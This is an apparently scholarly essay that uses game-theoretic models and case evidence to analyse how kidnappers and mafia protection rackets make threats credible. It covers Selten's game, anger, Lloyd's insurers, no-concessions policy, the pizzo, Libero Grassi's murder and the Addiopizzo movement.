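The family pays demands up to *D*₁ in full and offers nothing for demands above *D*₂. In between, it offers *W*/(2(1 − *q*)) − (1 − *a*)*D*/(2*a*), which falls as the demand *D* rises. With *a* at 0.25, *W* at 90 and *q* at 0.1, *D*₁ is 20 and *D*₂ is 33.3.

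| Ransom demanded | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 5 | 20.8% |
| 40 | 0 | 25% |

The kidnapper's best demand is *D*₁, which is 20 here, because the family responds to a higher demand with a lower offer. If the family had to pay either the full demand or nothing, the kidnapper could get 25, but the possibility of a partial offer reduces the ransom to 20.

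At this solution the family pays in full and the kidnapper never kills the hostage, so Selten's game explains why families believe the threat but not why kidnappers carry it out. One explanation is that the kidnapper misjudges the family. Suppose the family's loss is 45 in money terms instead of 90, perhaps because it is poorer. The critical demands halve to 10 and 16.7. If the kidnapper still demands 20, the family offers nothing and he kills the hostage a quarter of the time. Iqbal and colleagues instead suggest adding a constant β inside the bracket in Selten's formula. Even a family that pays in full then faces a risk of *a*β that the hostage is killed.

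In Selten's game, if better policing raises the probability of capture, *q*, from 0.1 to 0.4, the ransom rises from 20 to 30 because the family is more likely to recover it. The kidnapper's expected income from the ransom stays at 18. The risk of capture therefore deters kidnapping only through the penalty, *X*, and the kidnapper goes ahead as long as *aW*/(1 + *a*) is greater than *qX*.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on what happened to the hostage. It is *q*₀ after a release and *q*₁ after a killing. They also let the family's loss from a killing be *W*₁ if the kidnapper escapes and *W*₂ if the police catch him. The best demand becomes

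*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × [(1 − *q*₁)*W*₁ + *q*₁*W*₂]/(1 − *q*₀).

If the police try harder after a killing, so that *q*₁ is higher than *q*₀, a calculating kidnapper still releases the hostage. If *q*₀ is higher, killing may become the rational choice. A hostage who could identify the kidnapper after being released would raise *q*₀, which is the problem Schelling's kidnapper was trying to solve.

Iqbal and colleagues recommend putting extra police resources into *q*₁. This keeps release rational and also lowers the ransom, provided the family suffers more when the killer is still free. (One passage in the paper says the ransom rises, but the formula supports a lower ransom.) The recommendation looks weaker if the aim is to prevent kidnappings. With *W*₁ at 92, *W*₂ at 72, *X* at 100 and both chances of capture at 0.1, a kidnapping is worth 8 to the kidnapper. Raising *q*₁ alone to 0.4 reduces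 that only to 6.8, because nobody dies at the solution and the police never use the extra effort. Raising both chances to 0.4 reduces it to about −23, so the kidnapper would not attempt the kidnapping.

### Anger as a commitment

Selten assumed that a low offer might provoke the kidnapper, but his formula doesn't explain why. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, derive a similar reaction from anger. In their model, people become frustrated when they get less than they expected, and a frustrated person wants to hurt whoever is responsible. Frustration is the gap between the payoff someone expected and the best payoff they can still get. The person then maximises

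own money − θ × frustration × the other person's money,

where θ measures how strongly they react.

In the running example, an extortionist who was sure of receiving 10 and is refused has a frustration of 10. Walking away gives a utility of 0. Carrying out the threat costs the extortionist 5 and the target 50, for a utility of −5 + 500θ. The extortionist therefore carries out the threat if θ is above 0.01, even with no audience and no later targets. An extortionist who expected the refusal isn't frustrated, and so walks away.

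Anger can therefore work as a commitment. Unlike Schelling's bet, it leaves the two sides nothing to cancel after a refusal, because an angry person wants to carry out the threat.

Because frustration depends on expectations, the same game can have two equilibria. In one, the extortionist expects payment and would be furious enough to punish a refusal, so the target pays. In the other, the extortionist expects a refusal and does not punish it. Making a threat can move both sides from the second equilibrium to the first. If the target believes the threat, and the extortionist believes that the target does, the extortionist expects payment and would be angry enough at a refusal to carry out the threat.

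A threat might also make the target angry enough to refuse out of spite. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that their game has no pure-strategy equilibrium in which both sides would react with such anger. A threatener who foresaw the angry refusal would not be disappointed by it, and so would back down.

An experiment tested the theory on 294 people in 16 laboratory sessions. The first player could leave the second with $11 to $15 out of $20, or grab an extra $10. After a grab, the second player could accept the remaining $1 to $5 or destroy the whole $20. Each person played 20 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time, so punishing someone did little for the punisher's reputation. In half of the sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player decided whether to grab or, in a longer version of the game, before the first player confirmed that decision.

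Messages raised the share of first players who didn't grab from 41 to 58 per cent, and just over half of the messages contained a threat. In the shorter game, second players who had made a threat punished 43 per cent of grabs, while those who had sent some other message punished 18 per cent.

That gap probably overstates how much a threat changes the person making it, because the second players chose their own messages, and those who said they were readier to punish unfair offers sent more threats. Comparing whole sessions with and without messages avoids this problem, and the rate of punishment after a grab was 30 per cent in both. But messages also changed which first players grabbed, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of threats either. The best evidence may be the players' own plans, which the experimenters recorded in every round. In the shorter game, second players put their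 chance of punishing a grab at 45 per cent on average when they could send messages and 38 per cent when they couldn't, which suggests that threats make people somewhat more willing to punish.

The data support the most distinctive part of the theory, the role of expectations. Second players who had expected the first player not to grab were more likely to punish a grab. That expectation should make no difference to someone who cares only about money or about a fair division, since by then the grab has already happened. Second players were also less willing to act on their anger when it cost more. In the shorter game without messages, they punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1 and 8 per cent when it cost $5.

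In both of the model's pure equilibria, nobody is punished because each player correctly predicts what the other will do. In the laboratory, about 15 per cent of rounds ended in punishment, and the rate didn't noticeably fall with practice. This was probably because first players couldn't see how quick-tempered their partners were. As in Selten's game, emotion makes the threat believable, but the threat is carried out only when someone misjudges the other side.

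### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different patterns of refusal and punishment.

| | Targets' losses are hidden | The gang's investment is hidden | The extortionist gets angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | Those with the least to lose | Early targets, whatever they have to lose | Those who misjudge the extortionist's temper or expectations |
| How often punishment follows | After almost every refusal | After every refusal for some gangs, never for others | More often when the offer falls further short of what the extortionist expected |
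| What later targets do after a punishment | Those with little to lose keep refusing | Nearly all pay | Nothing changes unless they hear about it |
| Effect of secrecy | Punishing no longer deters anyone | Arming no longer pays | Punishment continues |

The best way to tell the two kinds of hidden information apart is to look at how targets respond to a publicised punishment. If targets were unsure whether the gang was armed, refusals should nearly stop after it burns one shop. If the gang is demanding more than some shops stand to lose, those shops will keep refusing even when they are certain of being punished. Refusals should then fall only when the gang learns more about its targets, for instance by seeing their accounts, or lowers its price.

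The best test for anger is whether the extortionist hides the harm. An extortionist who carries out a threat in secret gains nothing from other targets, so neither kind of hidden information explains the harm. The reason could still be calculated, such as getting rid of a witness. A second test is for the target to announce well in advance that it will never pay. An angry extortionist should then be less likely to punish the refusal, because it comes as no surprise. A gang that punishes to keep other targets paying has no reason to be more lenient because of the warning.

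Real cases will often involve both strategy and anger. A gang that wants a reputation for punishing refusals may recruit people with short tempers to do it. As long as others are watching, punishment driven by anger would then look the same as punishment meant to protect the gang's reputation.

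## What happens to hostages when no ransom is paid

A gang that burns down a shop after a refusal can still extort the rest of the street, but a kidnapper who kills the hostage loses any ransom the family might have paid later. In the running example, where a refusal was final, carrying out the threat cost the extortionist 5. If the kidnapper thinks there is an even chance of eventually getting 10, killing the hostage costs him another 5 in expected ransom.

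A kidnapper has good reason to try other things before killing a hostage. He can wait, since captivity does more harm every week, and he can frighten or injure the hostage without ending the negotiation. The political economist Anja Shortland, writing in The Conversation, describes a process some people call "wringing the towel dry", in which kidnappers keep pressing the family until it consistently answers that there is no more money. They release the hostage when holding on would cost more than they expect to gain from the next increase in the offer.

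Suppose that guards, food and the risk of a police raid cost a kidnapper the equivalent of $2,000 a week. The family opens at $20,000 and raises its offer each week, by $10,000, $5,000, $2,500 and $1,250. A kidnapper who sees the pattern should settle at $37,500, because another week would cost him $2,000 and raise the offer by only $1,250. If the family had added $10,000 every week, he would have kept holding out.

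### How insurers keep ransoms low and releases reliable

About 98 per cent of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come back safely, even though the ransom trade ought to fail for reasons Shortland explains in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016). The kidnappers and those paying them will probably never deal with each other again, neither side knows the other's limit, and police or rival gangs may intercept the money. A kidnapper who has the ransom could still kill the hostage to get rid of a witness.

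Shortland gives much of the credit to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where about 20 competing firms write or reinsure all kidnap insurance. After a kidnapping, the insurer sends the client an experienced consultant, who checks that the caller has a living hostage, advises on offers, prepares the family for threats and manages the delivery of the money. Insurers also tell each other in confidence how cases ended, so a gang that kills hostages after payment will find it hard to ransom the next one. Most of these ransoms are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

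Insurers bargain hard and still recover nearly every hostage, which they could hardly do if low offers often provoked kidnappers into killing, as Selten assumed in his formal game. According to Shortland, the few cases that go wrong mostly involve existing medical conditions or escape attempts.

Families want to pay quickly. But kidnappers who receive an immediate offer of a million dollars conclude that they can get much more, and news of easy money spreads among criminals. Future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. Insurers can't solve this by contract, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a particular negotiator had overpaid. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's prediction that either a single firm would take over such a market or a government would have to regulate it. Lloyd's combines elements of both.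 Its members compete for customers, but they issue standard contracts, follow the same procedure and share information, and Lloyd's can expel a firm that breaks the rules.

Somali piracy shows how rising ransoms encourage more hijackings. For decades, Somalis hijacked a few ships a year and released the hostages after a few months for low six-figure sums. Then some impatient shipowners and inexperienced governments offered millions to speed up the releases. The pirates were no more willing to kill than before, but they had learned how much owners would pay, and attacks multiplied until governments and shipping companies spent heavily on security at sea.

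Insurance could encourage kidnapping because it makes more money available for each victim's ransom. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which the kidnapper and the family are both self-interested and fully informed. Insurance lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, so it may reduce deaths, as long as it doesn't increase the number of kidnappings too much. Shortland argues that the Lloyd's rules keep that number down.

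The 98 per cent figure comes from cases in which a competent person negotiated and someone usually paid, so it is very weak evidence about what happens to hostages when nobody pays.

### How many hostages die

Most hostages survive even in less orderly markets. Gilbert (2018), in *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive*, put the survival rate at more than 90 per cent for Colombia's 40,000 hostages and 85 per cent for al-Qaeda's. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a study for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, found that Sunni jihadist groups killed 15 per cent of their Western hostages, compared with 5 per cent for other non-state groups.

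These averages include both hostages whose families or governments paid and hostages for whom nobody paid, and no public database reliably separates the two groups. Researchers instead compare hostages of different nationalities, because the American and British governments have a policy of not paying terrorist kidnappers, while several continental European governments reportedly pay.

The American no-concessions policy dates from 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two US diplomats hostage in Khartoum. According to Jenkins (2018), in the RAND Corporation review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the broadcast and killed both Americans and a Belgian official within hours. Nixon's answer to a reporter became general policy,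 though the government has never stopped families and companies from paying privately.

The think tank New America compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorist, militant and pirate groups between 2001 and 2016. The counts below come from its report *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), and the percentages in the fourth column are calculated from them.

| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered | Share murdered | Share freed by jihadist groups |
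|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (EU citizens only) |

Loertscher and Milton looked only at jihadist groups and found the same fourfold gap, with higher killing rates. Those groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. They released 85 per cent of Turkish hostages, 81 per cent of Italians, 69 per cent of the French, 24 per cent of the British and 16 per cent of Americans.

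### Killing one hostage to raise the price of the others

In March 2013, militants in Syria kidnapped two aid workers travelling together, David Haines from Britain and Federico Motka from Italy, and held them in the same prison. Motka went free in May 2014. Four months later, the Islamic State beheaded Haines. The Islamic State also murdered three of the four Americans it took in Syria, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity. Of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, 14 went home. The World's *They'll never admit it, but many countries pay ransoms* (2014), published in the week the American journalist James Foley was murdered, reported that six of the freed Europeans were French and Spanish journalists.

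Shortland has a commercial explanation for such killings. She told King's College London that "murder pays" because some governments react to a hostage's death by raising their offers for the survivors. Suppose a group holds ten hostages and expects $2 million for each of nine, but nothing for the tenth, whose government refuses to pay. If a public killing frightens the other governments into offering 10 per cent more, killing the tenth hostage brings in an extra $1.8 million. Killing one of the nine would raise only an extra $1.6 million from the remaining eight and forfeit $2 million. The group therefore kills the tenth hostage, even if everybody knows that hostage's government will never pay.

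When a government refuses to pay, kidnappers may kill the hostage to convince other governments that their threats are real. This is the reputation argument from the chain-store models. The refusal also removes the usual reason to keep the hostage alive, because a hostage who won't bring a ransom is worth little to the kidnappers.

An older case fits the same pattern. In 1970 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the American police adviser Dan Mitrione, a Brazilian consul and an American agricultural adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government refused. According to Jenkins, the group killed Mitrione after ten days and kept the other two for months. It released the Brazilian after his family reportedly paid a ransom, and the agricultural adviser after he had a heart attack.

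But the Islamic State had motives besides money. The World called Foley's murder revenge for American air strikes, and Jenkins points out that the group publicised its atrocities to prove its conviction and attract recruits. He adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. When a group gains from the killing itself, the target has little reason to think that paying will help, as with Shavell and Spier's extortionist who gains from the harm. Still, the release of 14 Europeans suggests that the Islamic State kept many of its bargains, at least when a hostage's death was worth less to it than the ransom.

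### Whether refusal gets the hostage killed

The gap between nationalities is large, but American and British hostages differ from French and Italian ones in more than their governments' willingness to pay. The United States and Britain fought in Iraq and Afghanistan and later bombed the Islamic State. Jenkins notes that jihadists killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other groups killed only 6 per cent of theirs. The British government's policy was the same in both cases, so the captor's identity evidently mattered a great deal. Private ransoms may explain part of the difference, because many of the other groups wanted cash and could get it from families or employers.

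The timing of the deaths also casts doubt on a simple link between unpaid ransoms and killings. Loertscher and Milton found that 73 per cent of jihadist killings of Western hostages came within the first 30 days, although these groups kept most Western hostages for three to six months. Kidnappers who gave up waiting for payment would kill later. Early killings look more like the work of groups that wanted to kill the hostage, or that set a short ultimatum and carried it out.

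France is a better comparison because jihadists dislike it for much the same reasons as they dislike the United States. Yet they released 69 per cent of their French hostages. In 2010, after a failed raid to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid, and New America concludes that the tougher policy led to more deaths.

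Five of those 12 deaths, however, resulted from rescue efforts. The kidnappers murdered Germaneau after the raid, and four other French hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for actual or threatened raids. One in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage. In Yemen in 2014, the South African Pierre Korkie died in an American raid hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

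Refusing to pay probably makes a political group more likely to kill the hostage. The French and Italian release rates are hard to explain otherwise. But the fourfold gap between Americans and other Westerners overstates the effect, because it also reflects war and rescue attempts.

### Whether refusal prevents the next kidnapping

Jenkins found little sign that refusing to pay ransoms protects Americans from being kidnapped. Governments usually defend the policy on that ground, reasoning that kidnappers will leave people alone if they know they will get nothing for them. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. With an average of about eight cases a year, any effect of the policy would be hard to see. Americans still top the list of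 victims' nationalities, followed by the British.

Jenkins suggests that some kidnappers don't know the policy, some don't believe it and many don't care. Those who don't care include criminals who expect a family or company to pay, and guerrillas who really want something from the local government. Washington also undermined its own message in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get American hostages out of Lebanon. The kidnappers seized more people as the arms arrived.

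Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached a very different conclusion. They used a statistical model to find dates when the average rate of kidnapping changed, and estimated how kidnappers' past successes affected later kidnappings. For 2001 to 2013, they estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimate was 26 to 57 per cent.

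New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Loertscher and Milton likewise found that nationality seems to affect a hostage's fate but not who gets kidnapped. They think kidnappers often seize whoever happens to be within reach.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because New America compares countries with each other, while Brandt and colleagues follow groups of countries over time. If a ransom for a French hostage led a gang to kidnap more foreigners, and the gang couldn't tell French aid workers from American ones before seizing them, kidnappings of both nationalities would rise together. A comparison between countries would then show no effect of paying, even though paying had caused the whole increase. In that case, a country that refuses to pay would get little protection from its own policy, because other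 countries' payments would also put its citizens at risk.

Another weakness of the comparison between countries is that it doesn't account for how many citizens of each country were within reach of kidnappers. Americans may top the list simply because there are more of them abroad, and France may have many hostages in North Africa because many French people work there.

The estimates over time also have problems. Wars in Iraq, Syria and the Sahel gave armed groups more people to kidnap and safer places to hold them while bargaining, so kidnappings and ransoms would have risen together even if neither caused the other. The record of concessions also seems incomplete. Jenkins reports that Brandt and colleagues counted concessions in 23.8 per cent of cases from 2001 to 2013 for the ten countries with a reputation for paying, which include France and Italy. Loertscher and Milton's release rates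 for French and Italian hostages are around three times as high. Either jihadists let many of these people go for nothing or the data miss many payments. Before 2001, the rate of recorded concessions was higher for Americans, at 23.1 per cent, than for the ten countries, at 20.2 per cent.

Cases from individual countries show more clearly that paying can invite repetition. Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Argentina's government refused such demands, so the guerrillas targeted companies instead, whose ransoms climbed from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The Argentine groups could make $1 million from one executive, while Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

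Jenkins thinks arresting kidnappers matters more than refusing to pay them. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic cases, often with the FBI's help, yet kidnapping for ransom hasn't flourished in the United States because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

Even if Brandt and colleagues are right, refusing to pay might not save lives. Suppose jihadists kidnap 100 of a country's citizens while it refuses to pay, and would kidnap between 164 and 187 if it paid. At the 12 per cent death rate for other Westerners, 20 to 22 of the hostages taken under a policy of paying would die. Refusal would therefore reduce deaths among hostages only if the death rate under refusal stayed below roughly 20 per cent, and for Americans it was 47 per cent. This rough calculation attributes none of the American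 death rate to hostility, and it ignores the suffering of the extra captives and the people a group kills using the ransom money.

### What the records leave out

A ransom can be a large source of funds for a militant group. Lewis (2026), in *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says*, reported that a ransom paid in Mali in late 2025 had helped to finance militant advances across West Africa. Most of the money went to JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, which has an estimated 7,000 to 8,000 fighters. The full $50 million would come to more than $6,000 per fighter. New America's argument that ransoms for Westerners were only a minor source of income for the Islamic State doesn't apply to a poorer group that receives a single payment this large.

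Nobody has officially said who paid. The UN report names neither the payer nor the hostage, according to *UN Links UAE Ransom to Sahel Militant Expansion* (2026), but regional sources say the United Arab Emirates paid for one of its citizens and two other foreigners. Secrecy can also make a payment look like a successful refusal. Kidnappers in Lebanon freed the American priest Martin Jenco after 18 months, although Kuwait hadn't released the prisoners they wanted. Until the arms sales to Iran became public, a researcher could have counted this as a release without concessions.

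The newest figures for Americans are too small to support a conclusion. *Bringing Americans Home* (Richards, 2026), a report for the James W. Foley Legacy Foundation, counted eight Americans held hostage by non-state groups at some point in 2025. Only one was a new case, three came home, and the foundation recorded no deaths. The report leaves out kidnappings by criminals who mainly want a ransom, because families usually settle these privately and quickly. The US government doesn't publish full data. The most common kind of kidnapping therefore has the worst public records, and the insurers who know most about it have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

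### Kidnapping people who don't pay their "taxes"

In all these cases, the kidnapping comes before the demand, but in Colombia's civil war the demand often came first. Danielle Gilbert interviewed former members of the country's two main rebel groups, the FARC and the ELN, for *The Logic of Kidnapping in Civil War* (2022). She found that these groups lived mainly off protection rackets, "taxing" local people, and that they kidnapped those who evaded the tax. She argues that groups that tax local people are more likely to kidnap than groups with foreign backers or voluntary donations.

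The kidnapping itself therefore carried out a threat. Unlike most threats, this one was easy to believe, because the punishment made money. An extortionist who kidnaps the tax evader, spends 10 on guards and a hideout, and sells him back for 30 gains 20 and also frightens the neighbours into paying. He has reason to go through with it even if he is not angry or protecting a reputation.

An armed group that taxes people under threat of kidnapping must convince them that paying will protect them, since it would profit from kidnapping them either way. It has to refrain from kidnapping those who pay and stop its own members and any rival gangs from doing so. In *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, Shortland uses records of more than 35,000 Colombian kidnappings over 18 years to examine why armed groups abducted so many people when mafias usually collect protection money and leave the payers alone.

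## How protection rackets punish shops that refuse

A kidnapper usually bargains with one family over one hostage, but a protection racket collects from a whole street every month, and everyone on the street can see what happens to a shopkeeper who stops paying. Sicilians call the payment the *pizzo*. Balletta and Lavezzi studied what firms actually paid, using figures mostly from court documents for 1987 to 2007. The 120 companies paid an average of €689 a month, or €577 without one construction firm that paid about €14,000.

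Protection money is a small expense compared with losing a shop, but it can still be a heavy burden. A company twice the size of another paid only about 7 per cent more, so the Mafia took roughly 40 per cent of a small firm's operating profits and 2 per cent of a large firm's. Some firms also had to hire people or buy supplies that the Mafia chose.

According to *Shaping mafia power through extortion* (Scaglione and Punzo, 2025), the Mafia took large sums from a few targets in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly builders, including a fixed 3 per cent of public works contracts. From the 1990s it switched to a rule of "pay little but everyone pays". Much of the money supports jailed members and their families, so arrests can increase a clan's need for it. When police made arrests in Palermo's Noce district in December 2025, Cronache della Campania (2025) reported that the proceeds of at least six documented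 extortions had gone partly to members in detention.

Punishment usually starts small. Blitz Quotidiano's *Palermo racket colpisce con la colla attack* describes six attacks in three days in which collectors put glue in the padlocks of bars, shops and restaurants, by then a familiar signal. Owners who still refuse risk damage, arson, beatings and, in rare cases, murder. Gangs have reason to start with glue because it costs almost nothing and the owner can still open the shop, earn money and pay. The extortionist in the running example had only one punishment, at a cost of 5, but a gang with several needs the expensive ones only for targets who hold out.

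### Whether the protection is real

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that many people who pay a mafia get something in return. *Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) treats the Mafia as an industry that sells private protection. *Mafia*, an earlier essay republished as Gambetta (2000), gives the example of a Neapolitan coachman who complained in 1863 about a horse he had just bought. It slipped on slopes, was afraid of bells and had crashed into a flock of sheep. A member of the Camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the Mafia, used to check horse sales and take a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman regretted that this man was now in jail.

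The year before, the same man had helped the coachman sell a blind horse as a sound one. Gambetta suggests that such frauds may be good for the mafioso's business, because if buyers and sellers trusted each other, nobody would need a guarantor. The mafioso therefore protects some people and leaves others exposed to fraud.

In this account, a reputation for violence saves a mafioso from having to use it. Many began their careers with violent acts and later relied on the reputation those acts had earned them. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who wrote a study of Sicily in 1876, summed this up as "basta la fama" ("the reputation is enough"). Violence is risky and expensive, and the code of silence, shared business interests and family ties can partly replace it.

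Other scholars see protection rackets mainly as coercion. Scaglione and Punzo cite Raimondo Catanzaro's argument that the Mafia uses its control of violence to create the insecurity it then offers to remove. They also cite Alessandra Dino, who calls the pizzo, or protection payment, a "ritual of sovereignty" that matters as an act of submission. If Dino is right, a gang might punish a refusal even when the money is trivial.

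A model by Mehlum and colleagues shows how protection can be both real and manufactured. A gang that reaches a shop first can charge

*X* = *C*ₛ + θ*pC*,

where *C*ₛ is what the gang itself could steal, *p* is the chance that another gang turns up later, *C* is the harm that gang would do, and θ is the length of the future relative to the present. Suppose the gang could steal 4, and there is a 60 per cent chance of a later visit that would do harm of 10. With θ at 1, the gang can charge 10. Of this, 4 buys off the gang's own threat and 6 buys protection from its rivals. The shop gets something for the 6, but only because other criminals are around. Each gang therefore profits from its rivals' brutality, and from newspapers that exaggerate it.

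In the same model, violence against shops is worst at the start. If gangs reach half of 100 unprotected shops in the first period, they damage 50. In the second period they damage only 25, because half the shops now have a protector. Meanwhile, clashes between gangs rise from about 19 to 44.

The economist Bandiera reconciles the two views historically. The Sicilian mafia gained legitimacy by enforcing agreements for the upper classes, then used the power and violent reputation it had acquired to extort others. Palermo today also seems to have both kinds of payer. Addiopizzo's *Extortion in Palermo* (2026), a report by the city's best-known anti-racket movement, describes business owners who ask their own extortionist to get rid of competitors, recover debts or settle disputes with employees. In some areas, according to the report, they now outnumber those who pay out of fear and mistrust.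 A gang doesn't need to threaten such customers because it can stop helping them, but their competitors still have much to fear from it.

### Impostors and the shops that test them

When a gang's name makes people pay without violence, impostors have a reason to use it. Smith and Varese's *The role of information and reputation in the Mafia* models a racket in which "fakers" pose as mafiosi and demand money. In the simplest version, real mafiosi punish refusal if there are few police around, and fakers never do because they fear the police and the real Mafia. The gangs in Konrad and Skaperdas's models must first invest in the means to punish, but these mafiosi already have them.

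A shopkeeper has to judge whether the caller is a real mafioso and whether the police would deter him. In the running example, the demand is 10 and the harm is 50, so paying makes sense if the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent. Suppose 30 per cent of potential callers are real mafiosi and the rest might pose as mafiosi.

| Chance that police are scarce | Who demands money | What shops do | Refusals that lead to punishment |
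|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Only real mafiosi | Always refuse | 10% |
| 50% | Real mafiosi, and fakers some of the time | Sometimes pay | 20% |
| 90% | Real mafiosi and all fakers | Always pay | None, because nobody refuses |

In the middle row, if all the fakers joined in, the chance of punishment would be only 15 per cent and shops would refuse everyone. If no fakers joined in, the chance would be 50 per cent and every shop would pay, which would attract fakers. So some fakers join in, until only 40 per cent of callers are genuine. At that point shops do equally well by paying or refusing, and they refuse often enough to keep more fakers from trying.

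When an extortionist will demand money from the same shop twice, the owner can refuse the first demand to test whether he is a real mafioso or a faker. Exposing a faker saves the owner both payments, so refusing is more attractive than it would be with a single demand. A real mafioso also has more reason to punish the first refusal, because he may then collect the second payment. Under some conditions, even fakers will punish a refusal to pass as mafiosi.

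Violence keeps coming back because shops sometimes refuse to pay in order to weed out fakers posing as mafiosi, and some of the people they refuse are real mafiosi, who punish them. The punishments restore the Mafia's reputation, so shops pay more readily, and fakers return. Smith and Varese add that changes in policing, succession disputes within the Mafia and inflation can also set off violence until beliefs settle again.

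In Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, targets are unsure whether a single extortionist is the type to punish refusal, and one or two punishments can convince them. Shopkeepers here are instead unsure whether the man at the door belongs to the gang, and each new caller raises that doubt again. So even a gang with a well-deserved reputation for violence might still have to burn shops from time to time.

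### A simulated racket

Game theory shows how a shop should act at a given risk of punishment, but not how shopkeepers estimate that risk. A computer simulation based on the same game adds a simple rule for estimating it. The simulation places 1,000 businesses at random on a 33-by-33 grid, with between three and ten extortionists near the centre. In some runs all the extortionists are real mafiosi, and in others some are fakers. A business earns about 500 a month and faces a demand for 100. It expects punishment to cost 1,000,000, so it pays if it thinks the chance of punishment is at least one in 10,000.

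In the first version, businesses learn only from their own experience. After a punishment, a business puts the chance of another at 100 per cent, then divides that estimate by 1.1 at each step without one. A month has 30 steps and the fear lasts for about 100 steps, so one punishment secures three or four monthly payments. When punishing costs the extortionist 1, the racket can keep nearly everyone paying unless its territory is too large. When punishing costs 1,000, which represents heavy policing, each punishment brings in only 300 or 400 from the punished business, so the extortionists run out of money and every business refuses to pay.

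In the second version, businesses are also frightened when they see a neighbour punished. With the cost of punishment still at 1,000, this makes no difference if they can see only one or two squares away. Once they can see three squares or more, the racket begins to recover, because each punishment brings in payments from several businesses. When they can see far enough, most businesses pay and punishments are rare, as is usually the case in real rackets.

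Fakers also benefit from the wider audience. After 1,000 steps of the simulation, their average wealth was between 1.2 and 101.7 times that of the real mafiosi, since the fakers never paid for punishments. These figures probably exaggerate their success, because the simulation leaves out the risk that real mafiosi will catch them.

When businesses in the simulation could see very far and punishing was cheap, they all saw the same punishment and their fear wore off at the same time. They then all refused at once, and a single punishment made them all pay again. But seeing a punishment can only frighten these simulated businesses. They can't get angry, agree to stand together or go to the police.

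### The murder of Libero Grassi

Libero Grassi owned a clothing company in Palermo. On 10 January 1991 the *Giornale di Sicilia* published his letter telling his "Dear Extortionist" that he would not pay. According to Addiopizzo's *Area 0*, he hoped others would follow. Instead, fellow business people accused him of seeking publicity, and he became isolated. He kept campaigning and appeared on national television. On 29 August, gunmen shot him near his home on his way to work.

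FIRSTonline (2022) suggests that, in the Mafia's eyes, Grassi may have committed a worse offence by publicising his refusal than by refusing. This fits the reputation models. If he had quietly stopped paying, the Mafia would have lost only his payments, but his letter put at risk the payments of everyone who read it. His isolation made the murder more effective, because there was no group of refusers to carry on without him.

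The Mafia had killed business people before Grassi. Addiopizzo names 13 people killed between 1982 and 1990, including independent entrepreneurs and people who had refused to pay, and says Italy still had no public debate about extortion. The state responded to Grassi's death within months by passing an anti-racket law and setting up a solidarity fund for victims, according to 9colonne's *Defiance against the mafia*. Police arrested the murderer, Salvatore Madonia, and an accomplice in 1993, but their convictions became final only in 2008.

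Accounts differ on how the public reacted. La Gazzetta del Mezzogiorno's *Palermo commemorates Libero Grassi, slain by Mafia* (2016) credits his death with starting an anti-racket movement led by his widow, Pina Maisano. Addiopizzo says the trauma pushed extortion off the public agenda for years. Both could be true, since a few committed people can start a movement while most shopkeepers stay silent. The murder probably helped keep businesses paying for about a decade.

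The Mafia fared worse when it attacked people who could retaliate. In 1983 the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta decided to confess all he knew after half his family was murdered, and his testimony put nearly 500 suspects on trial. Gambetta uses the case to show that too much violence can break the code of silence it is supposed to protect. After the 1992 massacres killed the anti-mafia judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the state cracked down so hard that the Mafia avoided open confrontation for more than a decade.

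### Refusing together

Addiopizzo ("goodbye, pizzo") started in Palermo in 2004. It asks consumers to buy from businesses that don't pay protection money and helps owners who report extortion. It has mobilised about 800 firms and 10,000 citizens.

Both parts of the strategy change the calculations in the running example. If loyal customers are worth 3 a month to a shop that refuses, paying effectively costs the shop 13 instead of 10. Paying then makes sense only if the chance of punishment is above 26 per cent, instead of 20.

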